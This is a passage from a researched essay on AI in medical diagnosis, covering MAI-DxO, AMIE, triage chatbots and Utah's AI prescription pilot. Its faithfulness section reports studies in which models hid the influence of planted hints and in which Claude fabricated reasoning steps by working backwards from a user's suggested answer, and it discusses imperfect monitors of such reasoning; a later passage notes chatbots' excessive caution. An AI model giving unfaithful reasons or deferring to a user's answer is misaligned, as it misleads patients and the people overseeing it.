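A third language model judged each diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counted as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would have been largely the same as with the published diagnosis. The 2025 version of the study reported these results:

| | Correct diagnoses (%) | Average cost per case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doctors without references | 19.9 | $2,963 |
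| o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5 | $7,184 |

Most of the advantage over doctors came from o3 itself. A single panel's gain in accuracy over o3 alone was not statistically significant, but its savings were. Weaker models gained more from the panel.

The 21 doctors had a median of 12 years' experience and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. All were generalists, and Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources, because the cases are online and a search could have revealed the answers. But doctors normally look things up, and they would refer many of these patients to a specialist.

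The peer-reviewed version, which *Science* published on 22 October 2026, includes a fairer comparison. 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83 per cent of the 304 cases correctly. General doctors scored 22 per cent without references and 36 per cent with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of cases based on American emergency admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and doctors 47 per cent. Lapid (2026) adds in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* that diagnosis cost less when MAI-DxO chose the tests than when doctors did.

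References therefore closed less than a quarter of the gap on the journal cases. Specialists might close much more of it. According to 박, the technology site TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams would handle cases this difficult in a real hospital. Nori and colleagues also ask whether AI should compete with one doctor or with a whole hospital team.

A bigger problem for autonomous diagnosis is that none of the journal's patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the study could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in someone with an ordinary headache. Most primary care patients are very different from those in the journal, and a system tested only on cases like the journal's might suspect rare diseases too often.

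The simulation also differs from a real consultation. When someone ordered a test that the original doctors had not done, the gatekeeper invented a result that fitted the case. Doctors reviewed 508 of its answers, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. But the gatekeeper answers accurately in clinical language, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the results do not establish any effect on patients' health. Lapid reports that the next test, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will examine how well the system triages people in emergency waiting rooms.

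### AMIE and its first real patients

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) talks with patients directly. In 2025, Tao Tu and colleagues at Google reported an experiment in which actors played patients and typed messages to either AMIE or a primary care doctor. Specialists who reviewed the consultations rated AMIE higher on most measures, including diagnostic accuracy and empathy. Doctors rarely consult by text chat alone, so the format probably favoured AMIE.

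In 2026, Google and Beth Israel Deaconess reported a study of AMIE with real patients. Before an urgent-care appointment, 100 adults described their problem to AMIE in a text chat. A human supervisor watched each conversation and could stop it, but none had to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the one that doctors had settled on eight weeks later for 90 per cent of the patients, and ranked it in the top three for 75 per cent. Reviewers compared AMIE's plans with the doctors' without knowing which were which, and found AMIE's about as safe but less practical and less cost-effective.

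These results are encouraging, but the study was small and had no control group. None of the 100 conversations was stopped, but the true rate of stopped conversations could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. Every patient also went on to see a doctor, so this was still physician-mediated diagnosis. The study cannot show what would have happened to the one patient in ten whose diagnosis was missing from the list if they had been advised by AMIE alone.

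### Testing whether written reasons are faithful

MAI-DxO's panel leaves a written record of its debate, and Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* argues that orchestration makes a system more transparent and easier to audit. A doctor can see in the record when Dr. Challenger raised an objection and how the panel responded. But the same network wrote both the objection and the reply, and the record does not show why the network accepted the reply.

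A language model's written reasoning may be informative, because the model reads its own earlier words before producing the next one, so a step it has written down can affect the answer. *The AI Black Box* (2025), an essay from Massachusetts General Hospital, distinguishes hard problems, which a model may be unable to solve without writing out its steps, from easy ones, such as spotting an obvious abnormality on an X-ray. On an easy problem, the model may explain itself only because it was trained to, and the explanation could then differ from the real process without affecting the answer. The essay offers no measurements, but the distinction makes sense, and it suggests that a model's stated reasons may be least reliable when the diagnosis looks most obvious.

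Researchers can test faithfulness by planting a cue. For a medical model, the test might go as follows:

1. The researchers give the model a set of cases and record its diagnoses.
2. They add an irrelevant cue to each case, such as a remark that a receptionist suspects heartburn, and run the cases again.
3. They select the cases in which the diagnosis changed to the one that the cue suggested.
4. They read the model's written reasoning in those cases and count how often it acknowledges that the cue influenced the diagnosis.

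The result is

share of admitted cues = cases where the reasoning admits the cue's influence / cases where the cue changed the answer

Suppose the receptionist's remark changes 200 of 1,000 diagnoses to heartburn, and the written reasoning acknowledges its influence in 50 of those 200, or 25 per cent. In the other 150, a reader would find an argument about the patient's diet or the timing of the pain, with no sign that the remark had changed the diagnosis. Language models can also give different answers to the same question by chance, so researchers have to repeat the cases without the remark to find out how many diagnoses would have changed anyway.

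Medical studies provide good evidence that such cues influence AI recommendations. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which patients' demographic and socioeconomic details changed the recommendations although they had no clinical relevance. In other research, non-clinical changes to patients' messages affected which treatment they were offered. These findings match the first three steps of the test. A model that recommended fewer scans for uninsured patients would rarely need to mention insurance, because for almost any patient it could find a respectable medical reason not to scan. MGH similarly argues that each explanation might look appropriate, and that the bias would show up only when someone compared many patients.

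The best-known results for the fourth step come from general questions. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Explanations that left out the hint's influence tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

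Both models are now well out of date, and their successors may mention the cues they use more or less often. A developer who wants patients to rely on written reasons would therefore have to repeat the test with medical cases on the model in use, and again after each update. Even a perfect score would cover only the cues that testers thought to plant. Researchers faced the same limitation with the letters on COVID-19 X-rays.

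### How far researchers can see inside the model

Interpretability research could provide a more direct test, by comparing what a model writes with what happens inside it. In the same work that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku found the capital of Texas, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a medical case. A woman 30 weeks pregnant had pain in the upper right of her abdomen, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests. Asked to choose one more symptom to ask about, the model chose disturbed vision. The researchers traced this choice through an internal pattern for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named. When they suppressed this pattern, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

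So a doctor who assumed that the model was checking for pre-eclampsia would have been right. But the same researchers found a case where the model's stated reasoning was made up. They gave it a difficult calculation and an answer that a user claimed to have worked out. The model's written steps looked ordinary, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to find a middle step that would lead there. A medical model might likewise work backwards from a diagnosis that a patient had found online.

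Each of these traces took specialists a lot of effort, and nobody could produce one for every patient. Anthropic's newer tool, which turns internal states into sentences, is quicker to use. In an update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but Lindsey adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

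An imperfect monitor could still be useful in diagnosis. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives unfaithful reasons for 20 of 1,000 patients, and that the monitor detects 80 per cent of these cases but raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the others. It would flag 16 unfaithful explanations and 49 faithful ones. Doctors would review only 65 patients instead of 1,000, although about three in four alarms would be false. The monitor would miss the other four unfaithful explanations, so those patients would receive misleading reasons with no warning. That might be acceptable for advice about a rash, but much less so for chest pain.

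MGH warns that future models may do more of their reasoning in internal numbers and less in words. Their written reasons would then reveal less, and doctors and regulators would depend more on tools like Anthropic's.

### Correct diagnoses by unsafe routes

A patient could come to harm before a model reaches its diagnosis, even if the model's reasons are faithful and the final diagnosis is correct. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues published an audit of this risk. It covered 96 heart patients from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from the American hospital database MIMIC-IV, and a set of 108 published cases from several specialties, called ASCENT.

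The researchers replayed each case in stages. At each stage, the AI saw only its own earlier decisions and the results that doctors could have had by then. It had to recommend tests and treatment and decide whether the patient could go home. The researchers hid the doctors' opinions and plans from it. A language model then rated every decision for potential harm, from 0 for none to 3 for severe, and separately for whether it was clinically acceptable. Clinicians also rated a sample of the cases, and the researchers used these ratings to correct the overall rates.

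Of the hospital cases that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2 per cent included at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm (76.2 per cent for MIMIC-IV and 39.6 per cent for ASCENT). In most of the failures, the AI omitted an urgent action or settled on a diagnosis too soon. Chen and colleagues give the examples of a heart patient who doesn't get an anti-clotting drug on the first day, and a high-risk patient whom the AI plans to send home early. The systems with the most accurate final diagnoses did not necessarily make the safest decisions.

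The figures sound alarming, but they count whole cases, and a long case has more opportunities for error. The hospital patients had almost five stages on average, so about four decisions came before the final one. If each had an independent 18 per cent chance of being unsafe, the share of cases with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.18)⁴ ≈ 0.55

An unsafe rate of nearly one decision in five is still far too high for software that works alone.

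The results call for caution for other reasons too. The ratings cover possible harm, and no patient received any of the recommended care. The raters were told to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time, but they knew the final diagnosis, which can make an early mistake look more obvious than it was. The language model and the clinicians also disagreed more about harm than about anything else. The MIMIC-IV and ASCENT figures come only from smaller models that the researchers could run on their own computers, whereas the researchers also tested the more powerful GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the hospital cases. It is hard to know how bad 55 per cent is without rating doctors in the same way.

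The audit still seriously challenges the usual way of testing these systems. MAI-DxO's score depends on its final diagnosis and the cost of its tests. A panel could leave a dangerous condition untreated for three days, reach the right diagnosis on day four, and get full marks.

The researchers also tested whether feedback could correct an AI's errors. They returned to the first serious error in a case and either told the system to reconsider or explained what was wrong, what it should have done and why. Across 150 errors, telling the system to reconsider fixed 24.8 per cent and a full explanation fixed 73.6 per cent. But the system introduced a new potentially unsafe decision 30.2 per cent of the time after a full explanation, compared with 19.7 per cent when it was only told to reconsider.

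This matters for autonomous diagnosis because a patient can rarely give the full explanation. Someone who replies "are you sure?" to a chatbot gives it something close to the bare rejection. A doctor could explain more, but would have to keep checking the chatbot's decisions after the correction, since the next one might be wrong in a new way.

### Reasons that somebody can check

A patient can check some of a model's stated reasons without knowing whether they are faithful. For example, she can look at her calf to see whether it is swollen, and check in a textbook whether a swollen calf can be a sign of a clot.

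*HeartAgent* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for heart disease that does part of this automatically. Several language model components propose diagnoses, criticise them and quote the findings in the patient's notes that support each one. Another component then searches reference books for passages that link each finding to the disease. In one case, the system proposed a possible diagnosis of amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the organs, partly because the patient had carpal tunnel syndrome in both wrists. It found a cardiology manual that lists this as an early sign. It reported that it had found no reference for another finding, very high protein in the urine.

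When the component reported that a reference supported a reason, it was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. It identified 78 to 81 per cent of the reasons that references supported. But HeartAgent's diagnoses were much less accurate. Its top three had an accuracy of 56 to 59 per cent against experts' diagnoses on records from the University of Minnesota. A wrong diagnosis can come with true statements and real references, because most symptoms fit several diseases.

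Checking each step also becomes harder as the reasoning gets longer. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026) tested language models on 301 questions that clinicians had written about patients' records. Some required a single fact, such as the patient's allergies, while others required a summary of several specialists' advice. GPT-5.4 answered 37.8 per cent of the one-step questions correctly and 23.5 per cent of those with four or more steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 30.6 to 17.6 per cent, and letting it reason at length before answering did not significantly reduce the decline. Scores were low even on the simplest questions, partly because the models saw only the first 8,000 characters of each record. Still, the decline is a reason not to trust a diagnosis just because it comes with many steps of reasoning.

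Checkable reasons cover only what the model wrote, and this is their most serious weakness. Many of the failures in the audit by Chen and colleagues were omissions, and a patient cannot check the reason for a test that is missing from the model's answer. A separate system could look for missing steps by comparing each case with a guideline, but only for problems that have a clear one.

### What "solving" opacity could mean

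In the most demanding sense, an explanation is a complete account of the mechanism, which would let researchers follow every step from the patient's words to the diagnosis. Developers could then search a model for faults that nobody had suspected, such as the chest drain shortcut. The account would not necessarily help patients, who could not follow it any more than they could read the model's weights. Nobody is close to producing such an account, so requiring one would probably amount to banning diagnosis by language models.

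A second possibility is a faithful statement of the main reasons in each case, which best fits the argument for waiting. If the statement showed that a model had ruled out a heart attack because the patient was young, a doctor or a second program could recognise the bad reason and block the advice. Nobody can yet guarantee that a model's stated reasons are faithful, but researchers can measure their faithfulness by planting cues and by comparing the written reasons with the model's internal activity. A regulator could set a minimum faithfulness score for a particular use, as the FDA set a minimum sensitivity for retinal software.

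In the least demanding sense, a model explains its reasoning if it gives reasons that people can check against the patient and the medical evidence, even if those reasons don't match what happened inside the network. Current systems can already do some of this. Hatherley and colleagues point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments either, so accepting such reasons from a model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

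Whether the reasons must be faithful or only checkable depends on what the explanation is for. In the argument for waiting, the doctor has two jobs, catching the software's errors and giving the patient reasons for a decision. Checkable reasons could help a lot with the second. Mary, whose doctor could not tell her why hormonal treatment scored so low, might be satisfied with trial results for women like her, even if the network had reached its ranking in some other way. Checkable reasons are much less useful for catching errors, because a model that relied on a shortcut could still support its answer with good references. Catching that kind of error requires either faithful reasons or tests that expose the error without using reasons.

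## Patients using chatbots without a doctor

Millions of people already ask chatbots about their symptoms and then decide for themselves whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey in which 41 per cent of people who get health information from AI said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to seek care. It also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five of which were about personal symptoms or a condition.

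Chatbot makers often add a disclaimer that their products are not for diagnosis. Gizmodo reports that Marty Makary, as FDA commissioner, told Fox Business in early 2026 that some software can provide health information without FDA regulation. But a person who stays at home on a chatbot's advice is still relying on an autonomous diagnosis.

### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether language models help ordinary people make this decision. Between August and October 2024, the Oxford team recruited 1,298 British adults and gave each of them one or two of ten written scenarios, such as the sudden onset of a severe headache. The participants had to imagine that the symptoms were their own and answer two questions:

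- What level of care do you need? The five options ran from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance.
- Which medical conditions did you consider relevant to that choice?

Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the relevant conditions. An answer to the second question counted as correct if it included at least one condition on their lists.

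The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups had to consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) at least once per scenario. The fourth, the control group, could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows, in per cent, how often the models were right on their own and how often they mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant.

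| | Right level of care, alone | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition mentioned to participant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 64.7 | 94.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | 48.8 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| Command R+ | 55.5 | 90.8 | 73.2 |

Participants who used the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that it did so in a little under half of cases.

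### Where the information was lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only about 69 per cent of conversations with participants. One reason is that participants left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answer could be.

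The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The model correctly advised one to get emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Participants included at most about half of these conditions in their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

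Common ways of testing medical chatbots would have missed this. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model acting as the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, but their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. The same problem may affect MAI-DxO's simulated cases.

The models in the experiment are now more than two years old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Participants earned £2.25 and read about an illness they didn't have, so they had less reason to be careful than someone with a real headache. They also couldn't check their own bodies for symptoms the scenario left out. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether people who use them will do better.

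### When the chatbot asks the questions

A large Google study suggests that better questions can recover much of the first loss. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13,917 people who described their own symptoms to a chatbot in the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot. In one, the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four asked follow-up questions, either taken from the standard list that medical students learn or chosen by the model.

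Two weeks later, the app asked users whether a clinician had given them a diagnosis. A result counted as accurate if the AI's top five diagnoses included the clinician's. The versions that asked questions were on average 27.6 per cent more accurate than the user-led one. Accuracy was 77.5 per cent with the standard questions and 72.1 per cent with the model's own questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

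Clinicians also read 517 of the conversations and wrote their own lists of diagnoses. When only one of the two lists was right, the right list was the AI's about 2.6 times as often as the clinician's. The clinicians could not ask questions or examine anyone, so this doesn't show that the AI would diagnose better than a doctor in a clinic. Only 1,228 users, about 9 per cent, reported a diagnosis, and the researchers could not check these reports.

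The study is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can get the necessary facts from ordinary people with real symptoms. But Breda and colleagues evaluated the AI's list of diagnoses, not what users decided to do. A person given five possible diagnoses still has to judge which of them matters, and the Oxford participants were very bad at this.

### Tests of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. One of its purposes is triage, or sorting people by how urgently they need care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days of the launch (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 case descriptions and submitted each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing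 one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately.

In 33 of its 64 responses to clear emergencies, or 52 per cent, the chatbot recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended too much care in 65 per cent of responses to cases that needed only rest at home, though it never sent these patients to an emergency department.

The 52 per cent figure comes from four descriptions of only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in a further 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises textbook emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how an illness is developing.

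An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". There is some support for this reply. The test had banned clarifying questions and required a single letter as the recommendation. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the format. They did not have access to ChatGPT Health itself. For the four emergency descriptions, the models recommended care that was not urgent enough in these shares of responses:

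| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies missed (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| Original | One letter, with the original restrictions | 16.7 |
| Original | Free text | 35.4 |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 20.8 |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50.0 |

All the misses in free text were recommendations to see a doctor soon, and many were conditional. For ketoacidosis, a typical answer was to get seen today, check glucose and ketones now, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scoring counted only the main recommendation, so this answer was a miss. A physician who reviewed two of these answers considered them appropriate and safe. The physician also did not agree that the asthma cases required an emergency department.

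The 52 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how many emergencies ChatGPT Health misses. But the replication doesn't show that such advice is safe either. A conditional plan works only if the patient follows the conditions. Someone without a ketone meter has to notice that her instruction is to leave for the hospital, and the Oxford results suggest that many people would miss it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important missing experiment would let the models ask questions and get scripted answers before anyone scores their advice.

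Results in other triage tests vary widely with the model and the cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports 50 responses per model to high-risk respiratory cases. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8 per cent of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16 per cent and Grok 4.1 in 22 per cent. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five emergencies in a very small test, while the NHS's own online symptom checker missed one, so using a symptom checker instead of a chatbot isn't necessarily safer.

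Excessive caution is also a problem. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes research at TU Berlin on ChatGPT's tendency to send people to a doctor. A chatbot that nearly always gives this advice hardly helps anyone decide whether to see one, and it may lead to unnecessary appointments.

### How patients respond to explanations

ChatGPT Health gave reasons for its recommendations, and in the asthma case they show how it went wrong. It noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but discounted this partly because he could still speak in full sentences. A doctor may conclude from what she knows about asthma that the raised carbon dioxide matters much more than the ability to speak. The patient probably doesn't know how to weigh the two facts, so to him it may look like a careful explanation of why a worrying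 sign is harmless.

Experiments suggest explanations affect lay people differently from doctors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes work by Xu and colleagues in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with AI advice. Explanations, some written by a language model, increased automation bias among the lay people. Experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. The difference shouldn't be exaggerated, since many clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment followed a biased model even when a heat map showed its bias.

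Studies outside medicine have had similar results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made participants more likely to agree with a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. With an explanation, participants answered correctly 78.2 per cent of the time when the model was right and 17.2 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Explanations also made them less likely to ask a follow-up question. This is a particular problem in medicine, where the next question might bring out a symptom the patient hadn't mentioned. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and did not make people's decisions more accurate.

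Evidence is mixed on whether people can recognise bad medical advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and were willing to act on them. Results were more encouraging in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), where 115 people judged 15 pieces of chatbot advice and accuracy was the strongest predictor of trust. On average, 23 per cent of participants thought a piece of inaccurate advice was accurate, and another 19 per cent were undecided. For a headache with disturbed vision, 36 per cent accepted the inaccurate advice.

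Denecke and Gabarron decided which advice was accurate without asking a clinician, and some of the errors may have been easy to spot. Their study is still good evidence that patients do not believe everything a chatbot writes. More plausibly, people reject advice that conflicts with something they already know, such as that chest pain can be serious, but have little basis for judging other advice.

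They may then rely on how confident the chatbot seems. One Oxford participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6 per cent of the chatbots' ratings of their own confidence were high, including those for all 23 emergencies they failed to recognise. A system that handed cases to a doctor only when the chatbot gave a lower rating would therefore have missed all 23.

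A patient's opinion of an explanation is also a poor measure of its quality. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The lay people gave all the chatbots similar, favourable ratings. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians considered more accurate tended to be harder for lay people to understand. For Gemini, lay people had more trust in the answers that physicians considered more accurate. With so few raters, these patterns may not hold in a larger study, but developers shouldn't treat satisfied users as evidence of sound medical reasons.

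### Failures of reasoning and of conversation

A chatbot can fail a patient by reasoning badly from the facts it has. It can also fail because the patient never supplied an important fact, or misunderstood a good answer. Opening the black box would help only with the first kind of failure. Roughly,

share of patients who end up with the right answer = share who give enough facts × share of those whom the model answers correctly × share of those who take the right answer away

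Suppose 70 per cent of patients give the chatbot enough facts, the model reasons correctly from those facts 95 per cent of the time, and 50 per cent of patients who are given the right answer come away with it. These figures are chosen to resemble the Oxford results for naming a condition. About 33 per cent of patients would then end up with the right answer. If researchers understood the model well enough to remove every error in its reasoning, that share would rise only to 35 per cent. If the model's reasoning stayed the same, but 90 per cent of patients gave enough facts and 80 per cent came away with the right answer when given it, the share would rise to 68 per cent.

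The Oxford models, however, chose the wrong level of care 44 per cent of the time even with the full scenario, so their reasoning needed to improve too. An explanation of how the models worked might have helped developers find out why. ChatGPT Health also had a fault that looks more like a bad safeguard than a bad conversation. When a man reported suicidal thoughts, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses if he described only his symptoms, but in none if he added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on his risk. Researchers found this fault by changing the message and comparing the responses, without looking inside the model.

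Sometimes nobody can tell which kind of failure occurred. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. He had bromism, a rare form of poisoning, after replacing the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months. He had made the change after consulting ChatGPT. According to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*, he had asked how to remove chloride from his diet, but the doctors who reported the case could not verify the exchange. ChatGPT may have recommended eating bromide, or he may have misread an answer about another use, such as cleaning. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but a doctor who heard his plan could have asked what he meant to eat instead of salt.

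OpenAI responded to the case by pointing to its terms of service. It also said it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. Such prompts may not be enough, since Denecke and Gabarron found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion.

The argument for waiting therefore overlooks how patients would manage without a doctor. When a doctor uses an AI system, the doctor usually collects the facts and interprets the answer, so doctors could use AI for years without anyone learning how patients handle these steps alone. Solving the opacity problem in that time would not answer this question. Researchers could study it while keeping patients safe by extending the design of Google's AMIE study, in which patients talked to the AI before an appointment. Before the doctor came in, they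 would also ask each patient what she had understood and what she would have done at home.

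## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

In Utah, patients can get some prescriptions by talking to a chatbot. Since January 2026, AI from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions. In October 2026, the state authorised another company, Nolla Health, to use AI to assess people with acne and prescribe their first treatment. Doctors check every decision at first, and are meant to check fewer once the AI has a record of matching their decisions, even if nobody can explain its reasoning.

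### Setting a licensing rule aside by contract

Normally, only licensed professionals can authorise prescriptions in Utah. Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to waive such a rule for one company, through a contract that the agency in charge of the rule must also sign. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

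Each contract must specify how the company may use its AI, what safeguards it must have, what it must tell customers and what it must report. A contract lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, for 12 months each time. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the contract at any time, for any reason. To qualify, a company must show, among other things, that its product could bring substantial benefits that may outweigh the risks. The Act doesn't require proof that the AI is as accurate as a doctor, or an explanation of how it reaches its decisions.

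A state can't waive federal law. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

Doctronic signed its contract in October 2025. The published version, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), says the Division will not penalise the company for letting unlicensed software authorise renewals. Nor will it discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on them, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. The Utah office's *Frequently Asked Questions* assures patients that a licensed clinician remains responsible for their care and that the clinician's licensing standards are unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's contract. Patients can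 still sue, but the state has given up one of the usual ways of holding the named doctor accountable.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video appointments with doctors. In the pilot, its AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. A renewal has four steps:

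1. The patient proves who she is with a selfie and photo ID, and photographs the label or bottle of her current medicine.
2. Doctronic checks her prescription against Surescripts, an electronic record of prescriptions. If it finds a newer one with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
3. The chatbot asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.
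4. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or escalates the case to a doctor.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist who has doubts about a renewal can send it back to a Doctronic doctor.

Michelle Mello's commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number of permitted drugs at 192, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Their risks vary widely, as the list includes vitamin D but also apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed extra safeguards for these two drugs. The chatbot would ask about signs of bleeding and planned operations, the first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor after about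 90 days. In the same memo, the office defends the list by saying that it excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but also proposes requiring a recent blood test for anyone renewing chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list.

The original contract has doctors step back in three phases:

- Phase one: for the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
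- Phase two: for the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews every one afterwards.
- Phase three: doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

The AI becomes autonomous in phase two, because the patient may already have taken the drug when a doctor finds a mistake.

The state has since changed the first phase so that each group of drugs needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and the office's approval, before it can move on. If the groups match the nine or more classes in the contract's drug list, phase one will cover more than 2,000 prescriptions. This is a clear improvement, because 250 renewals mostly for blood pressure drugs would show very little about blood thinners.

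The contract lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. The company must also log every decision point, which it describes in its proposal as "full traceability of the clinical reasoning process". Such a log could help an investigator discover that the chatbot never asked about kidney disease. But it wouldn't necessarily show why the model treated a patient's answer as harmless, and the contract doesn't require anyone to test whether the recorded reasons are faithful, for example by planting cues.

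### The first five months

Before the pilot had produced any results, a state spokesperson told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to Doctronic's data (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). The figure probably comes from a study Doctronic submitted with its application. In 500 urgent-care video consultations, the AI's treatment plan was consistent with the doctor's 99.2 per cent of the time, but its top diagnosis matched only 81 per cent of the time. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term prescriptions.

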